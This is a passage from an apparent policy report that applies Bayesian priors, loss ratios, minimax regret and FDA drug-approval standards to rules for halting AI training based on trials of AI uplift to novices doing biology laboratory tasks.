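The calculation is simplest with the logarithm of the risk ratio, because its uncertainty roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The trial's ratio of 0.79 has a logarithm of about −0.24, and the width of the published interval implies a standard error of 0.61. The dangerous level in this example, a ratio of 2, has a logarithm of 0.69.

The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected can supply one prior. The panel's medians imply a ratio of 2.25, or 0.81 on the log scale. The forecasts do not directly give a spread for the ratio, so the spread of 0.6 used here is an assumption. With that spread, 95% of the prior probability lies between ratios of 0.7 and 7.3.

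When both curves are normal, the posterior is normal too. Its centre is a weighted average of the prior's centre and the trial's estimate, with the same weighting as for pooling two trials:

1. The prior's weight is 1/0.6² = 2.78, and the trial's is 1/0.61² = 2.69.
2. The posterior centre is (2.78 × 0.81 − 2.69 × 0.24) / 5.47 = 0.29, which is a ratio of 1.34.
3. The posterior spread is 1/√5.47 = 0.43.
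4. A doubling lies (0.69 − 0.29)/0.43 = 0.93 spreads above the centre, and about 18% of a normal curve lies beyond that point.

A sceptical prior could instead centre on a ratio of 1, with a spread of 0.35. Someone with this prior thinks AI probably makes little difference and sees a 2.4% chance that the ratio is 2 or more.

| | Forecasters' prior | Sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio at the centre, and spread on the log scale | 2.25, 0.6 | 1.00, 0.35 |
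| Weight of the prior, as a number of participants | 158 | 465 |
| Posterior ratio (95% credible interval) | 1.34 (0.58 to 3.10) | 0.94 (0.52 to 1.71) |
| Probability that the ratio exceeds 2, before the trial | 58% | 2.4% |
| Probability that the ratio exceeds 2, after the trial | 18% | 0.7% |
| Verdict with c = 10% | Halt | No halt |

The trial reduced both probabilities by more than two-thirds, yet a 10% trigger still results in a halt under the forecasters' prior and not under the sceptical one.

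The row on participants shows why by giving each prior's effective sample size, FDA's term for the number of trial participants who would provide as much information as the prior. The forecasters' prior provides about as much information as the whole trial, and the sceptical prior about as much as three such trials. FDA warns that a trial's performance depends more on the prior when the sample is small, and nine successes are a very small sample.

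The 18% also depends on the inputs. Calculating the standard error from the success counts gives 0.65 instead of 0.61, which raises the probability to 21%. Narrowing the forecasters' spread to 0.4 gives 28%, and widening it to 1.0 gives 11%. All of these probabilities exceed 10%, but whether the result meets a 20% trigger depends on which standard error the analyst uses.

Calibration would remove the disagreement between the two priors by cancelling their influence. Suppose the rule orders a halt when the probability of any uplift exceeds c, and has to keep false halts at 5% when AI makes no difference. With a standard error of 0.61, c would have to be about 98% for the forecasters' prior and 79% for the sceptical one. Both versions would then order a halt exactly when the observed ratio is at least 2.7. In a simple trial with one analysis, a calibrated Bayesian rule is therefore equivalent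 to a significance test. Forecasts or earlier trials can affect the verdict only if the rule gives up strict control of the false-positive rate.

### "Any uplift" and "dangerous uplift"

The Bayesian model that Hong and colleagues fitted after the trial gave a 77.8% probability that AI helped with the core tasks. Unlike the 18% above, this is the probability of a gain of any size, whether 1% or 300%.

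The model's published interval for the risk ratio, 0.69 to 2.35, allows a rough estimate of the probability that the ratio exceeds 2. On the log scale, the interval has a midpoint of 0.24 and implies a standard deviation of 0.31, which puts that probability at about 7%. The same approximation gives a 78% probability of any uplift, almost exactly the published figure, so it seems to fit well.

| Analysis | Probability that the ratio exceeds 1 | Probability that the ratio exceeds 2 |
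|---|---|---|
| The trial alone, with a flat prior | 35% | 6% |
| Forecasters' prior | 75% | 18% |
| Sceptical prior | 42% | 0.7% |
| Pooled model, core tasks | 78% | 7% |
| Pooled model, a further task of the same kind | 86% | 13% |

The probability of any uplift is slightly higher under the pooled model than under the analysis that uses the forecasters' prior, but the probability of a doubling is less than half as high. The pooled model's estimate is more precise, so extreme values are less likely. A rule that halted training when any uplift became more likely than not would trigger a halt under both analyses. A rule that halted training at a 10% chance of a doubling would trigger one only under the analysis that uses the forecasters' prior.

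The two triggers diverge further as trials grow. If AI truly raised success by 5%, a large enough trial would push the probability of any uplift towards 100% and the probability of a doubling towards zero. A trigger for any uplift can therefore halt training over a small effect if the trial is large enough, as the ordinary significance test can.

The last two rows of the table come from the same model and fall on either side of 10%, so a rule would have to specify the outcome as well as the model. It would also have to name the model in advance. Hong and colleagues compared four versions and chose the one that best predicted data left out of the fitting, but the runner-up scored almost the same. The versions broadly agreed on the pooled effect but differed on individual tasks. The team also used weakly informative priors, which only rule out implausible values, so the model's 7% does not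 reflect the forecasters' expectations.

### What may enter the prior

The FDA lets companies draw on earlier trials, laboratory data, records of ordinary care and expert opinion. It asks them to judge each source by its quality, design and relevance, including how recent it is and whether it covers the same kind of people, treatment and outcome. They also have to list the sources they left out and include evidence unfavorable to the drug.

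Earlier randomised trials are the strongest source of prior evidence. The FDA cites Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that it approved in 2022. Rebyota's main trial used a Bayesian model that included results from an earlier trial of the same product. For an AI uplift trial, the nearest equivalent would be a previous trial with the same laboratory tasks and a similar group of novices. The Active Site trial can provide prior evidence for the next one, provided that the rule allows for the change of AI model.

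Benchmark scores are plentiful and recent, but converting them into a risk ratio requires knowing how past scores have related to measured uplift. There are too few uplift trials to estimate that relationship well.

Forecasts translate directly into a prior, but those for the 2025 trial were far too high. Hong and colleagues point out that forecasters have also overestimated effects in social science experiments. The panel's medians implied about 30 successes, and there were nine. A prior on the ratio leaves out this part of the error. On the ratio alone the error looks modest, since under the forecasters' prior a trial like this one had about an 11% chance of producing a ratio of 0.79 or less. The forecasters therefore probably deserve less weight than the ratio alone would suggest.

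A mixture prior combines several priors, gives each a starting weight, and updates the weights according to how well each prior predicted the trial result. Suppose the forecasters' prior and the sceptical prior each start at 50%. The observed result was 2.4 times as probable under the sceptical prior, so the forecasters' weight falls to 29%. The probability of a doubling falls from 30% before the trial to about 6% after, so a rule with a 10% trigger would not halt training. For the rule to halt training, the forecasters' prior would have needed a starting weight of about 75%.

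The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey for Active Site, also had the panel record in advance how its estimates of biological risk would change with the trial's result. Parry and colleagues found that the respondents' risk estimates fell into a notably narrower range after they had seen the result and each other's forecasts. Some of that agreement may have come from seeing the other forecasts rather than from the trial's result. The revised forecasts already include the trial's evidence, so combining them with the trial's data counts the nine successes twice.

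Expert panels can supply a prior where there are no relevant trials. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a British trial of intensive radiotherapy for head and neck cancer, for which nine clinicians each spread their belief over a range of possible benefits. Two of the ranges did not overlap. The researchers averaged the nine distributions, which gave a median gain of 11 percentage points in disease-free survival and an 8% chance that the new treatment was worse. This average describes a typical clinician's opinion but hides how much the clinicians disagree. *Bayesian methods in HTA*, a British review of these methods in health care, warns that subjective priors show predictable biases and holds that a prior should be taken seriously only if the people who propose it set out the evidence behind it.

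### Discounting older models and easier tasks

Evidence from an older model or an easier task should count for less than evidence from the trial itself. The FDA discusses the same problem with children's medicines. If a company used its adult trials as a prior at full weight, the adult data alone might meet the criterion for success, and the trial in children could hardly change the conclusion. The agency therefore often finds it more reasonable to centre the prior on the adult estimate but widen its spread.

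A common method is the power prior, which weights each earlier participant by a discount factor between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the 153 people in the Active Site trial would count as about 77. Suppose a trial of the same size tested a newer model and found a ratio of exactly 2. With a flat prior, that trial alone would give a 50% probability that the true ratio is above 2. Adding the older trial at half weight would lower this to 27%, and at full weight to 14%.

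If AI models are getting better, an older trial probably underestimates how much a newer model helps, and discounting the trial widens the spread without correcting that bias. FDA allows a statistical model to include a term for bias when there is good evidence of its size. If analysts had reason to think that the newer model helped novices 1.5 times as much as the older one, they could multiply the older ratio by 1.5, and the 27% in the example would become 36%. The evidence for that factor would probably come from testing both models without people, which brings back the problem of translating benchmark scores.

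Evidence from easier tasks needs an even heavier discount. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices answering biology questions at a computer were about 3.5 times as accurate with AI. The interval for their odds ratio implies a standard error of roughly 0.24 on the log scale. If a rule gave this result full weight as a prior for laboratory work, the 57 people at computers would count as much as about 950 people in the laboratory. The probability of a doubling would then be 94% even after the Active Site result, compared with 23% if the rule gave the prior a tenth of the weight.

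The choice of discount factor therefore decides the verdict in cases like this, and no formula gives the right value. In a mixture prior, the weight on the component built from earlier evidence is the probability that this evidence applies to the present case, which experts can at least argue about. That weight also falls automatically if the new data disagree with the old, whereas the discount factor in a basic power prior stays the same whatever the trial finds.

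### Choosing the prior to get the verdict

The main objection to this approach is that interested parties will choose the prior that gives the verdict they want. An AI company would propose the sceptical prior and its critics the forecasters' prior, and both could defend their choice with evidence. A flat prior isn't neutral either. Spiegelhalter and colleagues point out that, for a medical treatment, a flat prior on the log scale implies that a relative risk above 10 is as likely as one below 10. The FDA notes that a prior that is uninformative on one scale can carry unintended information on another, so a prior that is flat for the risk ratio isn't flat for the gain in percentage points.

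One reply is to fix the prior in advance. The FDA expects companies to state the full prior and the method for choosing sources in the trial's protocol, and suggests that it can help to decide how much to borrow before anyone has seen the results of the earlier trials. This stops a party from fitting the prior to the data, but not from choosing a prior that no plausible data could overcome. With a sceptical prior whose spread was 0.2 instead of 0.35, the probability of a doubling would have been only 3% even if 40 of the 77 people with AI had succeeded, against five of 76 without it.

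A rule could cap the prior's weight at the number of people the trial enrols, which would prevent this. The prior with a spread of 0.2 counts for about 1,400 participants, nine times the size of the trial. The sceptical prior used above counts for 465, so it would also exceed the cap. Widening its spread to 0.61 would give it the same weight as the trial, and the posterior probability of a doubling would then be 3%, still below a 10% trigger. The forecasters' prior counts for 158 people and would need only a slight widening.

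Another reply is to report the decision under a range of priors. Spiegelhalter's *Incorporating Bayesian Ideas Into Health Care Evaluation* recommends a "community" of priors because many parties have a stake in such evaluations. Ideally, all the priors lead to the same decision. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a trial of neutron therapy for pelvic cancers. Ten clinicians and physicists had, on average, expected a modest benefit, while earlier trials with different doses had suggested harm. After 59 deaths, the interim data also suggested harm. Even with the more optimistic prior from the clinicians and physicists, the probability that neutrons were good enough to adopt was 0.4%, and the trial stopped recruiting.

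The Active Site trial did not produce this kind of agreement. For a prior with a spread of 0.6, a 10% trigger leads to a halt if the prior is centred above a ratio of about 1.7. Publishing that figure lets people debate whether 1.7 was a reasonable expectation in 2025, but a halt rule must still give a single verdict.

### The sceptic and the enthusiast

Spiegelhalter and colleagues turn a range of priors into a stopping rule. They check whether an apparent effect would convince a sceptic who doubts large effects, and whether a trial that appears to show little or no effect would convince an enthusiast who expects a large one. The trial stops early only if the evidence would convince the person inclined to doubt it, whom they describe as "an adversary who will need to be disillusioned by the data".

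The halt rule uses a sceptical prior, under which AI probably helps little, and an enthusiastic prior, under which it probably helps a lot. Training stops if the probability of dangerous uplift exceeds the threshold c even under the sceptical prior. The model passes if the probability is below c even under the enthusiastic prior. Any other result is inconclusive and leads to whatever interim action and follow-up the rule specifies.

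The two priors can come from the trial's own plan, which leaves the parties less room to choose them. The sceptic's prior centres on no effect, with a 5% chance that the effect is larger than the one the trial was designed to detect. The enthusiast's prior has the same spread but centres on the designed effect. Active Site designed its trial to detect a ratio of about 2.15, which gives both priors a spread of 0.47 on the log scale. After the result, the probability of a doubling is 1.7% under the sceptic's prior and 21% under the enthusiast's. A rule that halts training when this probability exceeds 10% is therefore inconclusive, because the two priors lead to different decisions.

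This method depends on a realistic design, as Spiegelhalter and colleagues caution. If the designers hoped for an effect that was far too large, the sceptic's prior becomes too wide to be sceptical. If the success rate is low, the data carry less weight than planned, so the prior counts for relatively more. At the success rates Active Site had expected, each prior would have counted for about a third as much as the data. With nine successes, each counted for 1.7 times as much as the data.

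The rule can also use the forecasters' prior for the enthusiast and the narrower sceptical prior, with its spread of 0.35, for the sceptic. With five successes in the control group and a 10% trigger, the verdicts would be:

| Successes among the 77 people with AI | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Training continues |
| 2 to 13 | Inconclusive |
| 14 or more | Halt |

The upper threshold is only one success above the 13 needed for statistical significance. If the control group again had five successes, a trial of this size would be inconclusive about 97% of the time when AI made no difference, and about 87% of the time when AI doubled the success rate. With 77 people in the AI group, success rates from 2.6% to 17% are inconclusive, but in a trial eight times as large with the same success rate in the control group, only rates from about 10% to 12% would be.

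The two priors also protect against acting too early when analysts look at the data several times. The sceptic's prior keeps a lucky early streak from causing a halt, and the enthusiast's prior keeps an unlucky one from clearing the model, because results from the first few participants cannot outweigh either prior. FDA accepts sceptical priors as an alternative to stricter boundaries for early analyses. *The what, why and how of bayesian clinical trials monitoring*, by Freedman, Spiegelhalter and Parmar, also proposes them as a way around some limitations of group-sequential methods, and illustrates the approach with a trial of drugs for colorectal cancer.

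A party that controls either prior can still influence the outcome. An extreme sceptic's prior makes halts nearly impossible, and an extreme enthusiast's prior makes clearance nearly impossible. In either case, most results lead to neither verdict, and the default action applies. The developer could instead nominate the sceptic's prior and a government body the enthusiast's, with the same cap on weight for both. Each side would then have a reason to want a larger trial, because it could get the verdict it expects only if the trial were large enough to overcome the other side's prior.

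## Weighing false halts against missed triggers

The right threshold for a Bayesian halt rule depends on the loss ratio, K, which is how many times worse a missed trigger is than a false halt.

### From the loss ratio to the threshold

A false halt has a loss of 1, a missed trigger has a loss of K, and p is the probability, after the trial, that uplift is at or above the dangerous level.

1. Continuing is a mistake with probability p, so its expected loss is p × K.
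2. Halting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is 1 − p.
3. Halting is the better choice when p × K is larger than 1 − p, which rearranges to p > 1/(1 + K).

Doctors use the same formula to choose between watching a patient and treating aggressively. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) traces it to Pauker and Kassirer (1975). One of the paper's examples is an American guideline that suggests considering a preventive drug when a woman's predicted risk of invasive breast cancer within five years is above 1.66%. Under the formula, that threshold implies that failing to treat a woman who will develop cancer is about 59 times as bad as giving the drug to a woman who won't.

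The table applies the formula to the Active Site trial, treating a doubling of the success rate as the dangerous level. The three probabilities come from the two priors in the Bayesian analysis and from Hong and colleagues' pooled model.

| K | Halt if the probability exceeds | Forecasters' prior (17.7%) | Pooled model (7.4%) | Sceptical prior (0.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Continue | Continue | Continue |
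| 9 | 10% | Halt | Continue | Continue |
| 19 | 5% | Halt | Halt | Continue |
| 99 | 1% | Halt | Halt | Continue |

The rule halts training when K exceeds (1 − p)/p, which is about 5 with the forecasters' prior, 12 with the pooled model and 150 with the sceptical prior. Someone who sets K at 1 and someone who sets it at 3 would therefore both let training continue under all three analyses.

The formula treats all missed triggers as equally bad, whether AI multiplied novices' success by 2.1 or by 10. It might be more realistic to let the loss from either error grow with the distance between the true uplift and the dangerous level, so that K compares errors of the same size. If the loss is proportional to that distance on the log scale, the break-even values rise:

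| Analysis | Break-even K, fixed losses | Break-even K, losses that grow with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters' prior | 5 | 11 |
| Pooled model | 12 | 44 |
| Sceptical prior | 150 | 1,150 |

They rise because the trial makes a very large uplift unlikely. A dangerous uplift would probably be only a little above a doubling, while a tolerable one may be far below it. A rule that states K but not how the losses grow leaves part of the judgement open.

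Dominitz and Manski warn that the threshold 1/(1 + K) is right only if the statistical model behind p is correct, and that a different threshold may work better otherwise. The pooled model may be wrong because it assumes that AI's effects carry over between tasks.

### Regret

The break-even values above range from 5 to 150 because the priors differ. Minimax regret, the criterion behind the rule for follow-up trials, needs no prior because it picks the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. With two actions, a rule's regret for a given true uplift is the probability that it chooses the wrong action multiplied by the loss from that mistake.

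Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, gives a medical example. Patients with a usually fatal cancer live for one year on average with the existing treatment. Researchers think that a new treatment will give them either a third of a year or five years. They run a trial with the conventional error rates, a 5% chance of adopting the new treatment if it is worse and a 20% chance of rejecting it if it is better. Manski compares this with a test that swaps the two rates:

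| Test | Regret if the new treatment is worse | Regret if it is better |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional (5% and 20%) | 5% of 2/3 of a year, or 12 days | 20% of 4 years, or nearly 10 months |
| Reversed (20% and 5%) | 20% of 2/3 of a year, or 7 weeks | 5% of 4 years, or 10 weeks |

The conventional test allows missed triggers, which cause the larger loss, four times as often as false halts. Swapping the two error rates cuts the worst-case regret from almost ten months to ten weeks.

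Manski and Tetenov add that the theory of testing gives no reason for the 5% and 20% conventions. They also compared two decision rules for a trial with 145 people per group and a success-or-failure outcome. Choosing whichever treatment did better has a worst-case regret of about 0.01, or one lost success per 100 patients. Using the standard test at the 5% level has a worst-case regret of about 0.05, which occurs when the new treatment is better by 8 percentage points but is not adopted about 60% of the time.

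Manski's recent critique of medical statistics discusses an early trial of a drug combination for severe COVID-19, in which 19 of 99 patients given the drugs died within 28 days, against 25 of 100 patients not given them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers reported that they had observed no benefit. American treatment guidelines then called the findings negative, citing the lack of significance. Manski accepts that it can be reasonable to put the burden of proof on a new treatment when the existing one is known to work well, but no such treatment existed in early 2020. A rule that puts the burden of proof on a halt similarly assumes that continuing to train is known to be fairly safe.

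Regret can also set the size of a trial. The designers of a melanoma trial with 1,939 patients accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-percentage-point difference in survival, a regret of 0.0085 (0.17 × 0.05). Manski and Tetenov calculated that 488 patients would have been enough to keep the worst-case regret at that level, using a measure of welfare that also counted a common side effect of surgery. Their calculation gives a loss the same weight whichever error causes it, so a halt rule needs a version with unequal weights.

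### The loss ratio inside a significance test

Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, distinguishes the regret of wrongly adopting a new action from the regret of wrongly rejecting it. He multiplies the first by a weight and finds the rule that minimizes the larger of the two worst cases. If the estimate is normally distributed, the best rule is to adopt the new action when the estimate exceeds some number of standard errors. Every one-sided significance test has this form, so each is the best rule for some weight.

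We can work out how a rule weighs false halts against missed triggers if it halts training when uplift is significant at the one-sided 5% level. The rule takes the new action, halting, only when the estimated uplift is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. The calculation treats any positive uplift as dangerous because the test compares the estimate with zero.

1. The worst case for false halts is a true effect about 0.4 standard errors below zero. The rule then orders a halt about 2% of the time, so the regret is about 0.008 standard errors.
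2. The worst case for missed triggers is a true effect about 1.45 standard errors above zero. The rule then fails to order a halt about 58% of the time, so the regret is about 0.84 standard errors.
3. The regret from missed triggers is about 102 times as large. The test is the best rule only for someone who counts each unit of loss from a false halt as 102 times as bad as a unit of loss from a missed trigger.

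Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of this literature, gives weights of about 102 for the 5% level and 970 for the 1% level. The same calculation gives the others:

| Significance level | How many times worse the test treats a false halt than a missed trigger |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 25% | 6 |
| 10% | 34 |
| 5% | 102 |
| 2.5% | 280 |
| 1% | 970 |

A legislature that copied the usual 5% test into a halt rule would be acting as if a false halt were a hundred times as bad as a missed danger of the same size, which few people who fear a pandemic would say. A null hypothesis that presumes danger reverses the weights. A rule that continues training only if the trial rules out the margin at the 2.5% level implies that a missed trigger is 280 times as bad as a false halt.

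The weight a test gives to false halts depends on the assumed prior and losses. With a flat prior and fixed losses, halting at the 5% level means halting when the probability of uplift exceeds 95%, which treats a false halt as 19 times as bad as a missed trigger. With the same prior but losses proportional to the size of the error, the ratio is 80. The test strongly favours continuing in both cases.

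Tetenov's method can also be applied to the Active Site trial without a prior. The trial's estimate is about 1.5 standard errors below a doubling. With a doubling as the dangerous level, the minimax-regret rule would halt training only if a missed trigger was at least 65 times as bad as a false halt of the same size. This figure relies on the normal approximation, which is rough with nine successes.

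Minimax regret can also produce decisions that look wrong for the trial that took place, because it evaluates a rule by its performance over all possible trials. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) compares minimax regret with significance testing across experimental subgroups. In 18 subgroups, the minimax-regret rule withheld a treatment that a significance test would have provided, two of them at the 5% level and 16 at the 10% level. In other cases, the rule provided a treatment whose estimated effect was negative. Many of the 18 had groups of very unequal size, unlike the Active Site trial, which had 77 people in one group and 76 in the other. A halt rule for trials with unequal groups would need to be checked for such cases before anyone agreed to follow it, because a government that sees a strange decision will be tempted to drop the rule.

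### Error rates that depend on the disease

Research on drug approval shows how the acceptable error rate changes with the harm each kind of error does. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used data on the burden of disease in the United States to estimate the harm from approving a useless drug and from rejecting a useful one. They calculated the significance level with the lowest expected harm for each of 25 deadly diseases, then compared it with the 2.5% that the FDA normally uses. The best level was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

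The 2.5% convention was thus about ten times too strict for one disease and somewhat too lenient for the other. On Tetenov's scale, using a 25% test means treating a wrong approval as only about six times as bad as a wrong rejection. Other people might estimate the harms differently, but the calculation leads to the sensible conclusion that regulators should accept weaker evidence when waiting does more harm.

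For halts, the same reasoning favours a lenient test when the danger is severe. With five successes in the control group, a rule that halted training when uplift was significant at the 25% level would require nine successes in the AI group instead of 13. The AI group's actual four successes would still not trigger a halt.

### What a halt costs and what it prevents

To put a number on K, someone has to decide what counts as a loss. The loss from a false halt is whatever the halt costs when there was no danger to prevent. The loss from a missed trigger is the harm that a halt would have prevented, minus what the halt would have cost. If a halt costs C, and would prevent harm worth B if the uplift is dangerous, then

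K = (B − C)/C, and the threshold 1/(1 + K) equals C/B.

The threshold probability of danger is the cost of the halt as a share of the harm it would prevent. A halt that costs $10 billion and would prevent $100 billion of harm is worth ordering if the probability of danger is above 10%.

The largest part of the cost C may be the benefits that a halt delays, because more capable models would also be useful in medical research and outside biology. Deaths from a delayed treatment count as much as deaths from an outbreak, although they are harder to trace to a decision. C also includes the money lost while researchers and computers stand idle, but it should count only losses to society as a whole. If customers move from a halted developer to another one, the first company's lost revenue is mostly the second company's gain.

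A halt also raises C because developers who comply fall behind those who do not, and who may be less careful. It lowers B too, since it prevents less harm if someone else trains an equally capable model a few months later. A halt that covers only one country can therefore justify a much higher threshold than one that covers every major developer.

The harm B from a missed trigger is mainly the deaths and damage that a more capable model would add. Harm from the model in the trial mostly doesn't count, because that model stays in use even if training halts. Setting B to the full harm of a pandemic would be a bigger mistake than including the trial model's harm, because a missed trigger only raises the probability of an outbreak.

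The rate used earlier was 0.02 percentage points of yearly outbreak risk for each percentage point of success among novices. At that rate, if a one-year halt keeps the success rate five points lower than it would otherwise have been that year, it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit is a thousandth of the damage from an outbreak.

| Damage from one outbreak | Harm prevented (B) | If the halt costs $10 billion | If the halt costs $50 billion |
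|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | Never halt | Never halt |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | Never halt | Never halt |
| $100 trillion | $100 billion | Halt above 10% (K = 9) | Halt above 50% (K = 1) |
| $1,000 trillion | $1,000 billion | Halt above 1% (K = 99) | Halt above 5% (K = 19) |

Damage of $100 trillion is close to a year of world output. It is also about equal to ten million deaths, at the roughly $10 million per life that American agencies use in cost-benefit analyses of regulations. On these inputs, a halt is worth considering only if outbreaks would do far more damage than the $1 trillion in the forecasters' definition.

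The inputs are weak, though. If each point of success added ten times as much risk, every figure for B would be ten times as large. A halt would also prevent harms outside biology, such as more capable cyberattacks, and B should include them if they are more likely when biological uplift is high.

### Is K very large?

The first argument for a very large K is that a government can lift a halt, but nobody can undo a pandemic. The second is that a missed trigger can leave a government unable to act later, because someone can steal a more capable model once a company has trained it, and nobody can withdraw a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once a company has published them.

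This is a good reason to set K well above 1, but not to make it arbitrarily large. A halt can be reversed only if someone learns that it was unnecessary and lifts it, and even then some of the harm is permanent. Patients may die while waiting for a treatment that the halt delayed, and a rival that overtakes the halted developers may stay ahead.

The argument also makes trials pointless if taken to its limit. The maximin criterion, which Manski discusses, selects the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of continuing is a catastrophe that a halt would have prevented, so maximin would lead to a halt whatever the trial showed. Manski quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who called the criterion "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 because no amount of evidence may be enough to change the choice.

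A finite K can have the same effect. The sceptical prior gave a 2.4% probability of a doubling, so a sceptic with a K above 41 would have halted training before the trial began. The result lowered the probability to 0.7%, which raised the break-even K to 150. The $1.9 million trial therefore changed the decision only for sceptics with a K between 41 and 150. Under the forecasters' prior, it changed the decision only for a K between about 0.7 and 5. Outside these ranges, the trial may still have been useful for other reasons.

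False alarms are another argument against a very large K. Developers who have sat through a needless halt may resist the next one, and politicians may repeal the rule. Suppose a false halt lowers the chance that developers obey the next justified halt by 10 percentage points, and there is a 50% chance that a justified halt will be needed. The false halt then adds an expected loss equal to 5% of the loss from a missed trigger, on top of its direct harm. Under these assumptions, K can't exceed 20 and the threshold can't fall below about 5%, however bad an outbreak would be, because a worse outbreak also makes the loss of trust more harmful.

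The 10 points are a guess, and the effect would probably depend on what people had expected. A false halt will look like the rule working as planned if the government has said in advance that most halts ordered just above a 10% threshold will be false, but it will damage trust in the rule if the government has presented every halt as a response to a proven danger. Missed triggers can also destroy trust, since few people would keep supporting a rule that had allowed a preventable outbreak. This loss of trust makes a missed trigger worse but does not remove the limit, because a larger loss also makes obedience to the next halt more valuable.

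Since a false alarm does less harm when it triggers stricter safeguards than when it triggers a halt, the two responses should have different thresholds. Suppose K is 99 for stricter safeguards and 9 for a halt. Under the pooled model, the probability of a doubling was 7.4%, which is high enough for safeguards but not for a halt.

### When nobody agrees on K

An obvious objection to a rule based on K is that people won't agree on its value, whereas a significance level would at least avoid that dispute. K has to combine deaths, money, rivalry between countries and trust in institutions, and a developer's estimate could easily differ from a biosecurity official's by a factor of a hundred.

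Philosophers of science have a long-standing reply based on inductive risk, the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements in their work because they have to accept or reject hypotheses. Carl Hempel held that a rule for accepting hypotheses has no clear meaning until someone has assigned values to the possible outcomes. Heather Douglas applied the argument to studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Too many false positives in such studies would lead to overregulation and too many false negatives to underregulation, so choosing a significance level also means choosing between those two harms.

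On this view, writing 5% into a halt rule implies a judgement about K that hardly anyone has examined. Epanomeritakis and Viviano similarly argue that, in economic policy, conventional significance levels are hard to justify when policies differ in their effects on welfare.

The reply shows that no rule is neutral, but its supporters sometimes claim more than it proves. The 5% test corresponds to a ratio of 19, 80 or 102, depending on how the losses grow and whether there is a prior, so a rule alone doesn't determine K. People can also have other reasons for a strict test. Epanomeritakis and Viviano cite economists who study tests as a way for people with conflicting interests to communicate, and a regulator might want a strict standard because it distrusts whoever ran the trial. Someone who defends the 5% test on such grounds doesn't have to believe that a false halt is a hundred times as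 bad as a missed trigger, but does have to show that the protection is worth the missed triggers.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, proposes measuring inductive risk by regret, because regret counts both the probability of each error and the harm it does. He criticises Rudner and Hempel for assuming that a scientist must accept one hypothesis and reject the others. A government can order a halt even if it thinks the uplift is probably tolerable, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance without believing the house will burn down.

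Manski also has society decide what counts as welfare and researchers decide which states of the world are possible. For a halt rule, a legislature or regulator would set K and the trial's scientists would report the probability of dangerous uplift. The scientists could also report the break-even K, so that readers with different values could decide for themselves whether a halt is justified. For the Active Site trial, they would have reported a break-even K of 5, 12 or 150, along with the prior or model behind each.

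People who disagree about K can also pay for a larger trial. The table shows how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of clearing a model that makes no difference. It assumes that 5% of the control group succeed, the prior is flat, and the dangerous level is a doubling of the success rate. The costs use the Active Site trial's average of about $12,400 per person.

| K | Threshold | People per group | Approximate cost |
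|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 360 | $9 million |
| 19 | 5% | 490 | $12 million |
| 99 | 1% | 790 | $20 million |
| 999 | 0.1% | 1,220 | $30 million |

Satisfying someone with a K of 999 takes only about 3.4 times as many participants as satisfying someone with a K of 9. If AI in fact tripled the success rate, a trial with 1,220 participants per group would also lead someone with a K of 1 to support a halt more than 99% of the time. A large trial can therefore lead people who will never agree on K to agree on whether to halt, unless the true uplift is close to the dangerous level.

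The division of labour that Manski describes is harder to maintain with small trials. In the Active Site trial, switching between the sceptical prior and the forecasters' prior shifts the verdict as much as a thirtyfold change in K would. A legislature that sets K and lets scientists choose the prior therefore gives them much of the decision.

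## How drug regulators decide from small trials

A large enough trial can lead people with different values to the same decision, but some diseases have too few patients for a trial that size. Drug regulators have had to decide what evidence they will accept instead, and the FDA publishes its conditions in detail. A halt rule could use some of the FDA's methods, but others depend on features of medicine that AI training lacks.

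### The ordinary standard

Since 1962, companies have had to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works before selling it in the United States. The law defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. It sets no significance level. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, describes a one-sided test at the 2.5% level as common practice. The agency long interpreted the law as generally requiring two adequate and well-controlled trials. According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA guidance confirms that multiple roads lead to substantial evidence of effectiveness* (2023), Congress made clear in 1997 that one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" could be enough.

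Requiring two successful trials makes a useless drug less likely to pass by luck. Such a drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial, or 250 in 10,000, and a chance of 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000, of passing two. The requirement also reduces power. If each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, both will detect it only 64% of the time.

A halt rule that copied this standard would hardly ever stop training. With five successes in the control group of the Active Site trial, the AI group would have needed 13 successes to reach the 5% level and 15 to reach the 2.5% level. Even at the 5% level, a trial of that size detects a doubling of the odds only about 24% of the time, so two trials in a row would both detect it about 6% of the time.

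### One trial instead of two

In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (February 2026), Prasad and Makary, the head of the FDA's biologics centre and the agency's commissioner, made one trial plus confirmatory evidence the default for new drugs. They argued that requiring two trials made sense when companies had little reason to expect the substances they tested to work. Companies now usually know a good deal about how a drug acts on the body before the main trial, and that knowledge also counts as evidence.

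Bayes' theorem makes the argument easy to check. If π is the share of tested drugs that work, the share of passes that are false after one trial is

0.025 × (1 − π) / (0.025 × (1 − π) + power × π).

For two trials, the 0.025 and the power are squared.

| Share of tested drugs that work | Power of each trial | Trials required | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 2 | 0.7% |
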